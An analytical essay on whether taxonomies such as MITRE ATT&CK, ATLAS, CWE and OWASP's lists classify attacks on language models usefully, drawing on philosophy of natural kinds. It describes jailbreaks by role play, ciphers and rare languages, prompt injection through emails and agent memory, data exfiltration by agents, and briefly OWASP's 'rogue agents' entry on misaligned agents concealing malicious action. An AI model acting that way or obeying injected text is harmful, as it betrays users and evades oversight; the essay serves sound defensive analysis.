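# Do attack taxonomies for language models divide failures usefully?

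## What an attack taxonomy is, and what makes its divisions useful

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks, or the failures they cause, into named classes. Researchers have made taxonomies for conventional software since the 1970s, and security teams now use them for large language models. Analysts assign a class to each incident they write up, testers work down the list of classes looking for gaps, and managers may count the incidents in each class to decide what to fix first. These uses depend on attacks in the same class having something in common beyond the label, which is disputed for language models.

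### One request, three disguises

Suppose a user asks a chatbot in plain English for instructions that could help someone hurt people, and the chatbot refuses. It then gives the same instructions when the user asks through a role play, then in a cipher, then in a rare language. Has the chatbot failed once or three times?

The refusal comes from *safety training*, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, developers first train a model on large amounts of internet text, which gives it both wanted and unwanted abilities. Safety training happens in the next stage, when developers train the model further on example answers and human preferences, partly to curb harmful outputs. The unwanted abilities can survive this training, and attackers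 try to recover them.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, so the user has found three of them. *Prompt injection* is attacker text that a model obeys instead of the instructions from the application or its user. The example would become a prompt injection if an attacker hid commands in a web page and the chatbot obeyed them while summarising the page for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues trace many such attacks to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Usage is not settled, though. They also write of an attacker who "injects" a jailbreak to override an application's instructions, which makes the two terms overlap.

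Other common terms describe different aspects of the same event. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' methods and its AI counterpart ATLAS, distinguishes an attacker's *tactic* (the goal at one stage), *technique* (the general method) and *procedure* (one specific way to carry it out). In a jailbreak, the tactic is getting past the model's refusal. Role play, ciphers and rare languages could be three techniques, each with many procedures. But a cataloguer could just as well classify jailbreaking as a single technique and these three as procedures.

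A *weakness* is a type of flaw that can become exploitable in a product, and the CWE catalogue lists such types. If the chatbot's maker relied on the model's own refusals and put no other check on its answers, that reliance may count as a weakness. A *vulnerability* is a specific exploitable flaw in one product, such as a gap in a particular version of this chatbot, and may get its own CVE number.

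A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a model or system goes wrong, named by its cause and not by the attacker's method. Perhaps the developers ran safety training mostly on plain requests in common languages, while the model learned ciphers and rare languages from the rest of its data. That would explain why two of the disguises worked. It explains the role play less well, since the role play is in ordinary English. A conflict between playing along and refusing may explain that one better, in which case the chatbot has failed in two ways.

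Finally, a *disposition* is a model's standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain kinds of circumstances. This chatbot may tend to comply unless a request looks, on its surface, like those it learned to refuse. If so, all three disguises work because of the same failure, and a determined user could keep inventing new disguises indefinitely.

So the count depends on the scheme, and nothing in the transcripts alone settles which count is right.

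### What it would mean to cut at the joints

Critics of a taxonomy often say it fails to "carve nature at its joints". The phrase goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates praises the skill of dividing things "where the natural joints are" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation) and compares those who lack it to a bad carver. He pairs it with the skill of gathering scattered particulars under one idea. Anyone classifying attacks needs both skills, because they could split one failure into three or lump three failures together. The metaphor includes no method for finding the joints, which later philosophers have tried to supply.

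Philosophers discuss such divisions as natural kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than the interests of the people who classify it. Being artefacts does not rule chatbots out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that "natural" describes the grouping, not the things in it, and that synthetic chemical elements are plausible candidates for natural kinds.

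Grouping attacks by appearance can separate attacks that work the same way or combine attacks that work differently. Critics of technique catalogues think the three disguises are one kind of attack in different forms, as diamond and graphite are both forms of carbon. It is equally possible that a single entry such as "role play" covers more than one kind, as the name "jade" covers two minerals. Some role plays may work because the model fails to separate fiction from reality, and others merely because the story buries the request in a lot of text.

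In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman observed that when one piece of copper conducts electricity, it becomes more credible that other pieces will. But learning that one man in a room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the man next to him is one too. "All copper conducts electricity" and "all the men in this room are third sons" have the same grammatical form, but only the copper example supports a prediction about other cases. For Goodman, an instance confirms a hypothesis only when it lends the hypothesis some credibility that carries over to other instances.

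He then showed that no purely formal rule will separate the good generalisations from the bad. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is green, and therefore also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds examined later will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

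Evaluators of language models often face a version of this puzzle. Suppose that a developer trains a model to refuse every role-play attack on a published list, runs the list again and records a refusal for each entry. The model may now refuse all role-play attacks, or only those on the list. These possibilities differ only over attacks that the developer has not tried, which are the ones that matter. Goodman's solution was to favour terms that have become entrenched through a record of successful predictions. Names for attacks on language models are only a few years old, so they have little such record.

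To explain why some classes support prediction, Richard Boyd described a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. No single property is essential. Members of a species, for example, share most of their traits because they share ancestors, exchange genes and live in similar surroundings, but an individual that lacks one of the traits still belongs. Applying this idea to attacks means looking for what in the model, its training or the surrounding system makes several attacks succeed together.

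Classes of attack may not stay stable for long enough to be useful. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people changes how they behave, so the people classifying partly create the kinds they claim to find. Something similar happens in security, where attackers read catalogues of attacks and developers train models on them. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, replied to Hacking that membership in any kind that helps us predict or explain must still depend on the causal structure of the world, whatever people call the kind. That seems right for attacks as well. A developer may well eliminate a class of attack by retraining a model, but only because retraining changes a cause, which renaming the class would not do.

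Critics of Boyd have also questioned whether a common mechanism is necessary. Human blood types vary within one species because the underlying genetics vary, and whoever is classifying partly chooses whether to look at the mechanisms people share or at those that differ. Matthew Slater's alternative, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Boyd's, requires only that the properties cluster stably, so that finding some of them makes the others probable. This suits language models because a tester can establish that two attacks succeed and fail together without examining the model's internals. But a tester who doesn't know the cause has little warning of when the pattern will break, for instance after the next round of training.

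Psychiatrists have long faced this uncertainty. They sort most conditions by symptoms and hope to find causes later. They succeeded with neurosyphilis, when a single bacterium was found to cause the psychiatric symptoms. Such successes have been rare, and researchers more often find that one diagnosis covers varied symptoms with varied causes. That record is a reason to doubt that every familiar type of jailbreak will trace back to a single hidden flaw.

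John Dupré drew a more permissive conclusion from cases like these. Cooks and gardeners do not count onions and garlic as lilies, while the botanical classification that he discussed put them in the lily family. Dupré saw no reason for either group to change its classification. Robert Wilson quotes him as saying that there is "no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution, and that the best way depends on both the purpose and the organisms. Dupré called this position promiscuous realism. It counts as realism because members of a class must share some objective property. The usual objection is that this requirement is too weak. Left-handed people share an objective property that matters to a maker of scissors, but we can infer almost nothing else about them from it.

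On the strict view, kinds form a hierarchy, so two of them may overlap only if one contains the other. The index by Vassilev and colleagues breaks this rule. It files prompt injection under four attacker goals: disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information and enabling misuse. They do this because one technique can serve several goals. A strict classifier would consider this overlap a defect, but Dupré would accept it as the result of combining two legitimate ways of sorting.

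### A warning from conventional software

Security researchers had the same trouble well before language models existed. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, began with a demanding standard borrowed from biology. A taxonomy should give each flaw exactly one place, just as each animal has one species, genus and family. It should also help designers anticipate flaws, help defenders detect them, and show how many instances of a larger class are already known, so that people can decide where to direct their efforts.

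They then applied three existing schemes to two well-known flaws. Two of the schemes, PA and RISOS, came from studies of operating systems in the 1970s, and the third was a more recent one by Taimur Aslam. Under every scheme, they could put each flaw in more than one class, depending on the classifier's viewpoint and the level of abstraction.

Slides for a course at UC Davis (2026) still use two old flaws, in the Unix programs xterm and fingerd, to compare classification schemes. The xterm flaw shows how the ambiguity arises. Xterm opened a terminal window and ran with the full powers of the system administrator. It could also record a session in a file that the user named. If the file already existed, xterm checked that the user had permission to write to it, and then opened it. Between these two steps, an attacker could substitute a file that only the administrator should be able to change.

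This flaw can be accurately described in three ways, each of which puts it in a different class. At the level of xterm, an object changed between the check and the use, so the program failed to validate what it opened. At the level of the operating system, a user could replace a file that a privileged program was about to write to, which looks like a fault in permissions. At a higher level of abstraction, the designer split an operation that should have been indivisible into two steps. Similarly, the same chatbot transcripts above could be counted as showing three techniques or one disposition.

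A few years later, Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, stopped trying to assign each vulnerability to a single category and proposed breaking it down into "primitive conditions", all of which must hold for it to exist. For xterm, the conditions would include a gap between check and use, and an attacker's ability to change the file during that gap, so removing either would remove the vulnerability. Bishop hypothesized that by preventing such conditions, defenders could also prevent vulnerabilities that nobody had yet discovered. Ideally, a taxonomy of attacks on language models would help defenders in the same way. But nobody can yet find such conditions by reading a model's parameters as confidently as a programmer can find those for the xterm flaw by reading the code.

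### Four tests of a useful division

A division is useful here if the members of a class are alike in ways that help with prediction or repair, not only in appearance. Four tests make this criterion specific enough to check against evidence.

One test of a class is whether some members predict the others, which is Goodman's question about copper and third sons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts categories such as "water" and "dog", which support many generalisations, with "things that make a noise when stepped on", whose members share only the property used to pick them out. To apply the test to ciphers, a researcher would try some of them on a range of models and check whether the results predict how each model handles an untried cipher. The class is useful only if results from one cipher predict results from another better than results from an attack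 outside the class, such as a role play, do. This comparison is needed because a poorly defended model will fail against almost any attack, so success with one cipher will predict success with a role play as well as with a second cipher.

*Do the members share a remedy?* Boyd's mechanisms and Bishop's primitive conditions both suggest this test. If developers train a model to refuse requests in one cipher, and requests in other ciphers stop working too, that is a reason to keep the class together. The remedy has to be reasonably specific, because a model that refuses everything is safe from all three disguises, and its safety doesn't show how they are related. Where the defender intervenes also matters. A filter that inspects the chatbot's answers, and can decode and translate them, might stop all three disguises even if they work through separate causes inside the model. A shared remedy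 is therefore valuable to the defender in its own right, but weaker evidence of a shared cause.

A useful taxonomy leads different people to assign the same case to the same class. Bishop and Bailey found that established taxonomies could fail this test even on flaws that experts understood thoroughly. Without such agreement, incident counts from two organisations are not comparable. Raw agreement can overstate a taxonomy's reliability, because two analysts who put nearly every case in one large class will often agree by chance. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that is possible above chance. If chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement, analysts who agree on 75 per cent of cases have a kappa of 0.5, because they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

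*Does coverage of the classes predict performance on unseen cases?* Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's classes that a defence detects or a benchmark tests, so it does not account for attacks outside those classes. Vassilev and colleagues state that they did not intend their own taxonomy to be exhaustive. Even within a class, a benchmark usually tries only a few examples, and these represent the rest only to the extent that results on some attacks in the class predict results on others. Researchers could test whether coverage is informative by comparing how defences with high and low coverage perform against attacks that appeared after the taxonomy was drawn up.

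A class can pass one of these tests and fail another. Everyone could agree on which attack texts contain an odd number of words, but that class would be useless for prediction and repair. Rare-language attacks are nearly as easy to recognise, but how well success with one predicts success with another may depend on how the developer chose languages for safety training. Failure modes tend to have the opposite problem. If the proposed cause is real, the class should predict well and point towards a repair, but two analysts reading the same transcript may disagree about the cause because the transcript does not show it. A scheme whose classes pass the first three tests may still leave out whole families of attack, so a developer could cover every class and still have a model that an inventive user can defeat.

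How much each failure matters depends on who is using the taxonomy, as Dupré would expect. A team that logs incidents can use classes that predict little, as long as everyone puts the same case in the same class. Developers deciding what to retrain need classes that predict more, and they may be able to tolerate some disagreement over borderline cases if the classes correspond to causes.

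## The case for listing attack techniques

Security teams that log attacks on language models often use a format that MITRE developed for ordinary computer networks. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX on a live part of its own corporate network. One team imitated known intruders and another tried to catch them, assuming the intruders had already got in. To measure how well the defenders did, MITRE needed a list of what real intruders do after a break-in, and that list became ATT&CK. MITRE wrote the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018).

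### How ATT&CK is built

Suppose an intruder on a company's network wants passwords. In ATT&CK the tactic is "credential access". One technique is to copy credentials that the operating system has stored. Sub-techniques are narrower versions of a technique, and here they differ in where the system keeps the credentials. A procedure is a documented instance, such as the hacking group APT28 reading credentials from the memory of a particular Windows process.

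A technique can serve several tactics, and a single procedure can involve several techniques, so analysts often give one event more than one label. Bishop and Bailey's complaint that experts could put the same flaw in several classes is weaker here, because MITRE never promised exclusive classes. Each sub-technique has only one parent, but Strom and colleagues justify this as a way to keep the catalogue maintainable rather than as a fact about attacks.

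MITRE also revises its classes when they stop working well. It introduced sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad and others very narrow. In April 2026, it split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to that month's *Updates* (2026). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks.

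The way MITRE decides whether a new behaviour deserves its own entry is evidence against the criticism that these catalogues only record surface tricks. Its curators consider what the behaviour achieves, how it works, who uses it, what it requires, and whether defenders would need a different way to detect or prevent it. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form and a badly written site passes them on to the database. Attackers can malform the input in many ways, but defenders detect and prevent all of them in much the same way. MITRE therefore described SQL injection under a broader technique, exploiting public-facing applications, instead of giving it its own entry. Asking whether defenders would need a different response is close to the test of a shared remedy, and here it led the curators to ignore differences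 in appearance.

ATT&CK's entries come mainly from public reports of intrusions, so most describe things attackers have actually done. MITRE also accepts some published research by *red teams*, who attack a system with its owner's permission, because intruders have been known to copy it. But most intrusions never become public, and those that do are more often on Windows than on Mac or Linux. A technique's absence from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it.

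Defenders can use the catalogue to practise against the known habits of a particular group, or to write detection rules for a behaviour instead of for one piece of malware. They can also mark which techniques they are able to detect and spend money on the gaps. Strom and colleagues warn against turning this last use into a checklist, since no organisation can realistically cover every technique, let alone every procedure. Researchers have since studied whether higher coverage makes a system safer.

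### ATLAS, the counterpart for AI systems

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates from 2020 and has the same structure. The 2026.07 release has 16 tactics, and MITRE links 14 of them to a tactic in ATT&CK (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026). The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers getting any level of access to a model, from a public interface to full knowledge of its internals. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparing an attack, for instance by training a stand-in for the target model or poisoning the target's training data.

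The number of techniques in ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in autumn 2025. The security company Vectra AI, in *MITRE ATLAS explained*, puts the number of techniques at 84 by that November. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with banks, technology companies and others contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes updates every month.

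Many of these entries rest on less evidence than those in ATT&CK. Strom and colleagues had foreseen that people would apply the format to areas with few reported attacks, where much of the content would be theoretical or come from red teams. They thought this could be useful but would not count as ATT&CK. In ATLAS, MITRE handles the problem by giving each technique a maturity label:

- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
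- *Demonstrated*: a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

In the 2026.07 release, for example, the technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and training data, is "Realized". Its sub-technique for datasets is only "Demonstrated", and searching journals for research that describes a victim's systems is only "Feasible". The labels let a team separate attacks that have happened from those that might. They do not indicate how much damage a technique does, or whether a defence against one example would stop the next.

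The emphasis has shifted most towards *agents*, which are language models that act through tools such as email, databases and web browsers. In autumn 2025 MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Several concern the agent's memory or a long-running conversation, where an attacker can plant instructions that keep working later. Others concern the agent's configuration files, which may hold passwords and show what the agent can access. Most of the rest are ways to get data out, for example by having the agent put confidential information into an email that looks like ordinary business. Shortly afterwards MITRE added "Lateral Movement", the tactic of moving from one system to another, and noted in its description that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary users.

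Each of the 14 entries names where the attacker's text ends up or what the agent then does. None specifies the attacker's wording.

### Naming attacks before explaining them

People who favour technique catalogues can admit that they do not know why most attacks on language models work. They argue that defenders cannot wait to find out. An investigator can establish from logs that somebody altered an agent's memory and that the agent later sent a file to an outside address, without a theory of what happened inside the model. Two investigators are also more likely to agree about those events than about a training flaw that neither can see.

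A common set of names matters because the people involved rarely work together. A bank that suffers an attack, a vendor that sells filters and a red team that tests a product need to know whether they are discussing the same thing. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defence, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that attackers and defenders within FMX used it that way from the start. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks gives a similar reason for trying the AI version. It found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". ATT&CK also works when AI is the attacker's tool rather than the target. Its October release includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and Anthropic has mapped the activity of accounts it banned to ATT&CK.

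This is a good argument for having a list, but it would apply to any list that people could use consistently. People who favor listing techniques in particular also need a claim about what attackers find difficult.

### The Pyramid of Pain

That claim comes from David Bianco, a security analyst who in 2013 drew a pyramid ranking the things a defender can detect by how much trouble losing them causes an intruder. Hash values, the digital fingerprints of particular files, are at the bottom. A defender can block a malicious file by its hash, but the intruder can get a new hash by changing the file slightly. Internet addresses are a little harder to replace, and tools are harder still. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top, and Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* calls them "sticky and expensive" for an adversary to change.

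An intruder who loses a technique has to learn a new way of working. In a passage of his post reproduced in the notes *Pyramid of Pain*, Bianco writes that an intruder would have to give up or start from scratch if a defender could respond quickly to many of the intruder's techniques at once. MITRE's *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) uses Bianco's point that detection higher up the pyramid burdens the adversary more to introduce a method for making detection harder to evade.

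A technique is worth listing because attackers cannot easily abandon it, so the entry stays relevant for years and a defence built around it keeps hindering them. If attackers could change technique as easily as they change a file's hash, a catalogue of techniques would go out of date about as fast as a list of hashes.

Critics think this is the situation with language models. Their argument has five steps:

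1. For detection and prevention, a technique is worth listing to the extent that attackers find it costly to replace.
2. In a conventional intrusion the cost is high, because an operating system offers few ways to do a given thing.
3. Language offers unlimited ways to say a given thing, and a capable model understands a great many of them.
4. Rewording a request costs the attacker nothing.
5. Ways of wording an attack therefore belong near the bottom of the pyramid, and a list of them is worth little more than a list of hashes.

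The claim about operating systems is true only at a certain level of detail. Strom and colleagues describe an intruder who wants to know how a computer connects to its network. A defender could record every use of the Windows program that displays this information, but the intruder can get it through a different command. They add that defenders often cannot know all the procedures for a technique in advance. Operating systems therefore also allow many variations, and the list is short partly because MITRE's curators group them. A fair comparison would be between techniques and families of wording, such as role play or ciphers, rather than individual sentences.

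Any method of copying stored passwords requires a program to read them from the place where the system keeps them, and a defender can watch that place. Disguising a request as a story requires no comparable step. All successful role plays may produce some common internal state in the model, but a defender would first have to find it, and grouping the texts under the name "role play" does not show that it exists.

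An attacker can reword an attack with almost no effort, particularly by having another language model do it, but finding a version that works can take many attempts. Critics are right that rewording is easy if one new attempt in three succeeds after a developer has blocked the known role plays, but if only one in ten thousand does, the attacker needs far more time and risks losing the account along the way. Researchers can measure this difficulty by blocking a class of attacks and counting how many attempts an adaptive attacker (one who observes the defence and changes the attack in response) needs to get through again. The number is likely to vary between models, and between families of wording on the same model.

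If the chatbot in the earlier example complies whenever a request does not resemble those it learned to refuse, attackers will easily find replacements for any technique its developers block. Entries for role play, ciphers and rare languages will then do little to help the developers block the next disguise. The entries would still be useful for writing up incidents, where it does not matter how hard a technique is to replace.

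### What changes when the model can act

The case for listing attack techniques is stronger for agents than for chatbots. An attacker might want a company's confidential documents and be able to get text in front of the company's agent, perhaps by sending an email that the agent will read. The attacker can word that email in any number of ways, but the attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the documents and then uses a tool that can send them outside the company. Every version of the attack must therefore use one of a limited number of tools. The agent's configuration lists these tools, and the company can log or block each call to them.

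Some evidence suggests that agent attacks recur in this way. In a notice on SecuritySenses, a security news aggregator, Zenity says that attack techniques against agents reappear across vendors with only small variations. Its example is ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce's products. Zenity helped to write the agent entries in ATLAS and sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if they are recognisable. Even so, if attackers had few routes to choose from, we would expect the same techniques to recur across different companies' products.

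OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of risks to web applications, has moved in the same direction. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new list for language models, its founder Steve Wilson advised defenders to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do. The wording of an attack then matters much less, because the controls are supposed to hold even after the model has obeyed the attacker.

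The reply doesn't help with a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions to the person who asked for them, because the answer itself is the harm and no tool is involved. A short list of tools also doesn't make malicious use easy to recognise, since an agent that emails a file to an attacker uses the same tool as one that emails a file to a customer. Strom and colleagues describe the same difficulty with intruders who log in through valid accounts, where defenders can rarely learn anything from the use of the account without further context. And an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer has far more options than one with three fixed tools, although ATT&CK already describes many of those options.

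The case for technique catalogues is therefore strongest when an attack must pass through a system that someone designed and can monitor, and weakest when everything important happens between the user's words and the model's answer.

### Lists that mix methods, goals and failures

Many teams encounter these ideas through OWASP's shorter lists, which include entries that are not techniques. OWASP published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language models in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the entries in order, with prompt injection first. OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce it with examples of real incidents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The table sorts the entries of both lists by the kind of thing each names, though some could reasonably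 go in another row.

| What the entry names | Language models (2026) | Agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A method of attack | Prompt injection; data and model poisoning | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse; memory and context poisoning; human-agent trust exploitation |
| An outcome, which may also be the attacker's goal | Sensitive information disclosure; unbounded consumption; misinformation; hidden context exposure | Agent goal hijack; unexpected code execution; cascading failures |
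| A flaw or exposure in the system | Excessive agency; supply chain risks; vector and embedding weaknesses; improper output handling | Supply chain vulnerabilities; insecure inter-agent communication |
| How the agent behaves | None | Rogue agents |

One attack can easily fall under three entries on the language-model list. If hidden text in an email leads an agent with too many permissions to reveal a customer's records, the method is prompt injection, the outcome is disclosure of sensitive information, and the flaw is excessive agency. This overlap is harmless for someone who wants a reminder of what to check, and it may help by pointing to three places to intervene.

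Listing attack methods alongside outcomes causes more trouble when people count incidents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project checked its experts' 2026 ranking against thousands of real incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although relatively few recorded incidents involved it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). They may have overrated it. The low count may also partly reflect how the list is divided, since an investigator who finds leaked records may log a disclosure without ever finding the injected text that caused it. Totals for methods and outcomes measure different things, so comparing them cannot settle which risk is greater.

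The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) is more systematic. It groups attacks on generative models by the attacker's goal and then by method, and treats the attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately. However, it names some goals after what goes wrong in the system, such as "availability breakdown" and "integrity violation", so the same heading describes both what the attacker wanted and how the system failed. This works for deliberate attacks, where the two usually coincide. But a model can also give out someone's private data in answer to an innocent question. That failure is the same as in an attack, yet it can't be classified by the attacker's goal because there is no attacker.

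OWASP's entry for rogue agents shows this problem most clearly. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", none of which is something an attacker does. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as covering compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. The security company PointGuard AI explains in *OWASP ASI10* that prompt injection or a tampered component may start the trouble, but that the entry concerns how the agent behaves afterwards.

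An agent turned against its owner by hidden text and an agent that acquired a bad tendency in training can therefore end up in the same class. Removing permissions or shutting the agent down will contain both, but they need different repairs. The owner of the first needs to keep the attacker's text out or limit its influence, whereas the second would behave badly without an attacker and may need retraining. Two careful analysts might also classify the first incident differently, since it fits under "agent goal hijack" as well.

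One can describe a misaligned agent by its techniques if one treats the agent itself as the intruder. Google DeepMind adapted the ATT&CK format for this purpose in June 2026, The Stack reported, while acknowledging that human and AI attackers differ.

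## The case for listing weaknesses

CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), another MITRE catalogue, sorts failures by what is wrong with the product. Its entries describe flaws that exist whether or not anyone attacks, while ATT&CK and ATLAS entries describe what an attacker does.

### From pillars to variants

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* describes four levels of abstraction, from most to least abstract: *pillars*, *classes*, *bases* and *variants*. Suppose a website runs text from its visitors as program code. The pillar is "improper neutralization", which roughly covers any failure to make input safe before using it. Below it is a class for injection, where a later component treats input as an instruction. The base "code injection" narrows this to program code, and the variant "eval injection" narrows it again to functions that evaluate text as code. A developer who knows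 the variant can look for calls to those functions and replace them, instead of searching the whole product as they would have to if they knew only the pillar.

MITRE defines a base weakness as one detailed enough "to provide specific methods for detection and prevention", and prefers to label vulnerabilities at this level. It forbids labelling vulnerabilities with its looser groupings, which exist only to help people browse.

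Many large software makers assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products and choose the CWE labels too. The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition fits the theft of a customer database well but fits a jailbreak less well, because a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions to the person who asked for them has not obviously harmed any of the three.

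### AI systems as software systems

In 2023 Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring published the article *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Spring put it more bluntly in the title of a talk, *AI Systems Are Software Systems*. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* cites both.

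If Spring is right, most of what can go wrong with an AI product is already in CWE. A company that offers a chatbot must write code to build prompts, store conversations, check permissions and display answers, and this code can have the same flaws as any other. MITRE's AI view includes 17 of the 944 weaknesses in CWE 4.20, and 13 of these are ordinary ones such as missing authorization. MITRE also writes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

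Recent data support listing weaknesses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, collected 1,359 vulnerabilities from 523 applications that use System One models, which return a quick decision with a probability instead of free text. They classified only 35 of these, under 3 per cent, as mainly cases where untrusted material in a prompt or in evidence was treated as trusted. Another 202 involved sending sensitive data where it should not go, and 174 exposed private data that the application held. The share of prompt-related flaws could well be higher for chatbots and agents. The first System One model came out only in September 2026, so attackers have had little time to work on these models.

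Listing weaknesses also avoids the main objection to listing techniques, because endless rewordings may succeed through only a few flaws in a product. A developer who adds a missing check on a chatbot's answers does not have to predict how the next attack will be worded.

The argument is weaker when the flaw is in the model itself. No line of code makes the chatbot comply with requests in cipher, so there is no line to correct. MITRE's partial answer is that CWE describes insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data, so a tendency learned from training data could count as a weakness. But developers already know about the behaviour from the incident. To be as useful as "eval injection", an entry would also have to specify what to change.

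### The four AI entries

CWE 4.20, released in April 2026, files four entries as specific to AI:

- *CWE-1039*: the product recognises inputs such as images or sounds, but does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- *CWE-1426*: the product uses a generative model and does not adequately check its output against a security, content or privacy policy.
- *CWE-1427*: the product builds prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to confuse users' text with the developer's directions.
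- *CWE-1434*: the product runs a model with settings that make wrong or unexpected output too common. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the output is.

CWE-1426 and CWE-1434 come closest to the ideal of a class that shows developers what to fix. A developer can see that nothing checks the output and add a check, or see that the temperature is too high and lower it. But CWE-1426 also covers insufficient checks, and reviewers may disagree about how much checking is enough.

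CWE-1039 is the only one of the four at the more abstract class level. MITRE's examples are images and audio, but the description could arguably also fit a text filter that lets a harmful request through because it is written in cipher. One analyst might file the cipher attack under CWE-1039, because the attacker fooled a filter, and another under CWE-1426, because nothing checked the answer. None of the four describes a model whose safety training covered too few languages.

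MITRE also has trouble separating AI weaknesses from ordinary ones. Three of the four entries, all except CWE-1039, appear again in MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, a group for weaknesses that are frequent in software without AI. A flaw in prompting a language model cannot be frequent in such software.

MITRE acknowledged a more basic difficulty in a note attached to the April release. It found it "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses", which is a serious problem for a catalogue meant to name the flaw instead of the attack. Its AI working group had discussed the problem many times, but much of the latest research was about attacks or how AI systems are built, and research on weaknesses was at an early stage.

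MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026, with 16 new weaknesses and a new data format. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), curators can now record that two entries overlap, list the aspects in which entries differ, and assign a flaw to a phase of AI development. The announcement reports no progress on distinguishing attacks from weaknesses. The prompt injection entry changed little, as shown by *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the copy published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. MITRE marked training as one phase in which developers can introduce the flaw, but kept the entry's name, parent and advice on repairs.

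### Can a developer neutralize a prompt?

Two outside contributors proposed text on prompt injection to MITRE in 2023. Max Rattray of Praetorian, a security company, submitted a fuller entry in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November as CWE-1427. MITRE classified the entry as a type of command injection, a flaw in which special characters in outside input change the meaning of a command. Developers neutralize such input by removing the characters or marking them as plain text. The name "improper neutralization" therefore implies that proper neutralization is possible.

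The advice on repairs in MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (CWE-1427) has the same implication. MITRE rates the effectiveness of sanitizing users' input as "High", and of separating it clearly from the developer's directions as "Moderate". But MITRE also explains there that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, so they often cannot distinguish the malicious ones. If so, it is hard to see what sanitizing would remove. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, lists no countermeasure for CWE-1427, although MITRE calls the D3FEND page experimental.

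MITRE gives an example where the advice does work. An application asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries whose numbers are supplied by users. An attacker can add instructions after a number. The application can prevent this by rejecting any input that does not have the exact form of a CWE number, which leaves no room for instructions. This works because the application needs only numbers from its users. The same fix would not work for an assistant that summarises emails, because it has to accept ordinary language, which can contain instructions.

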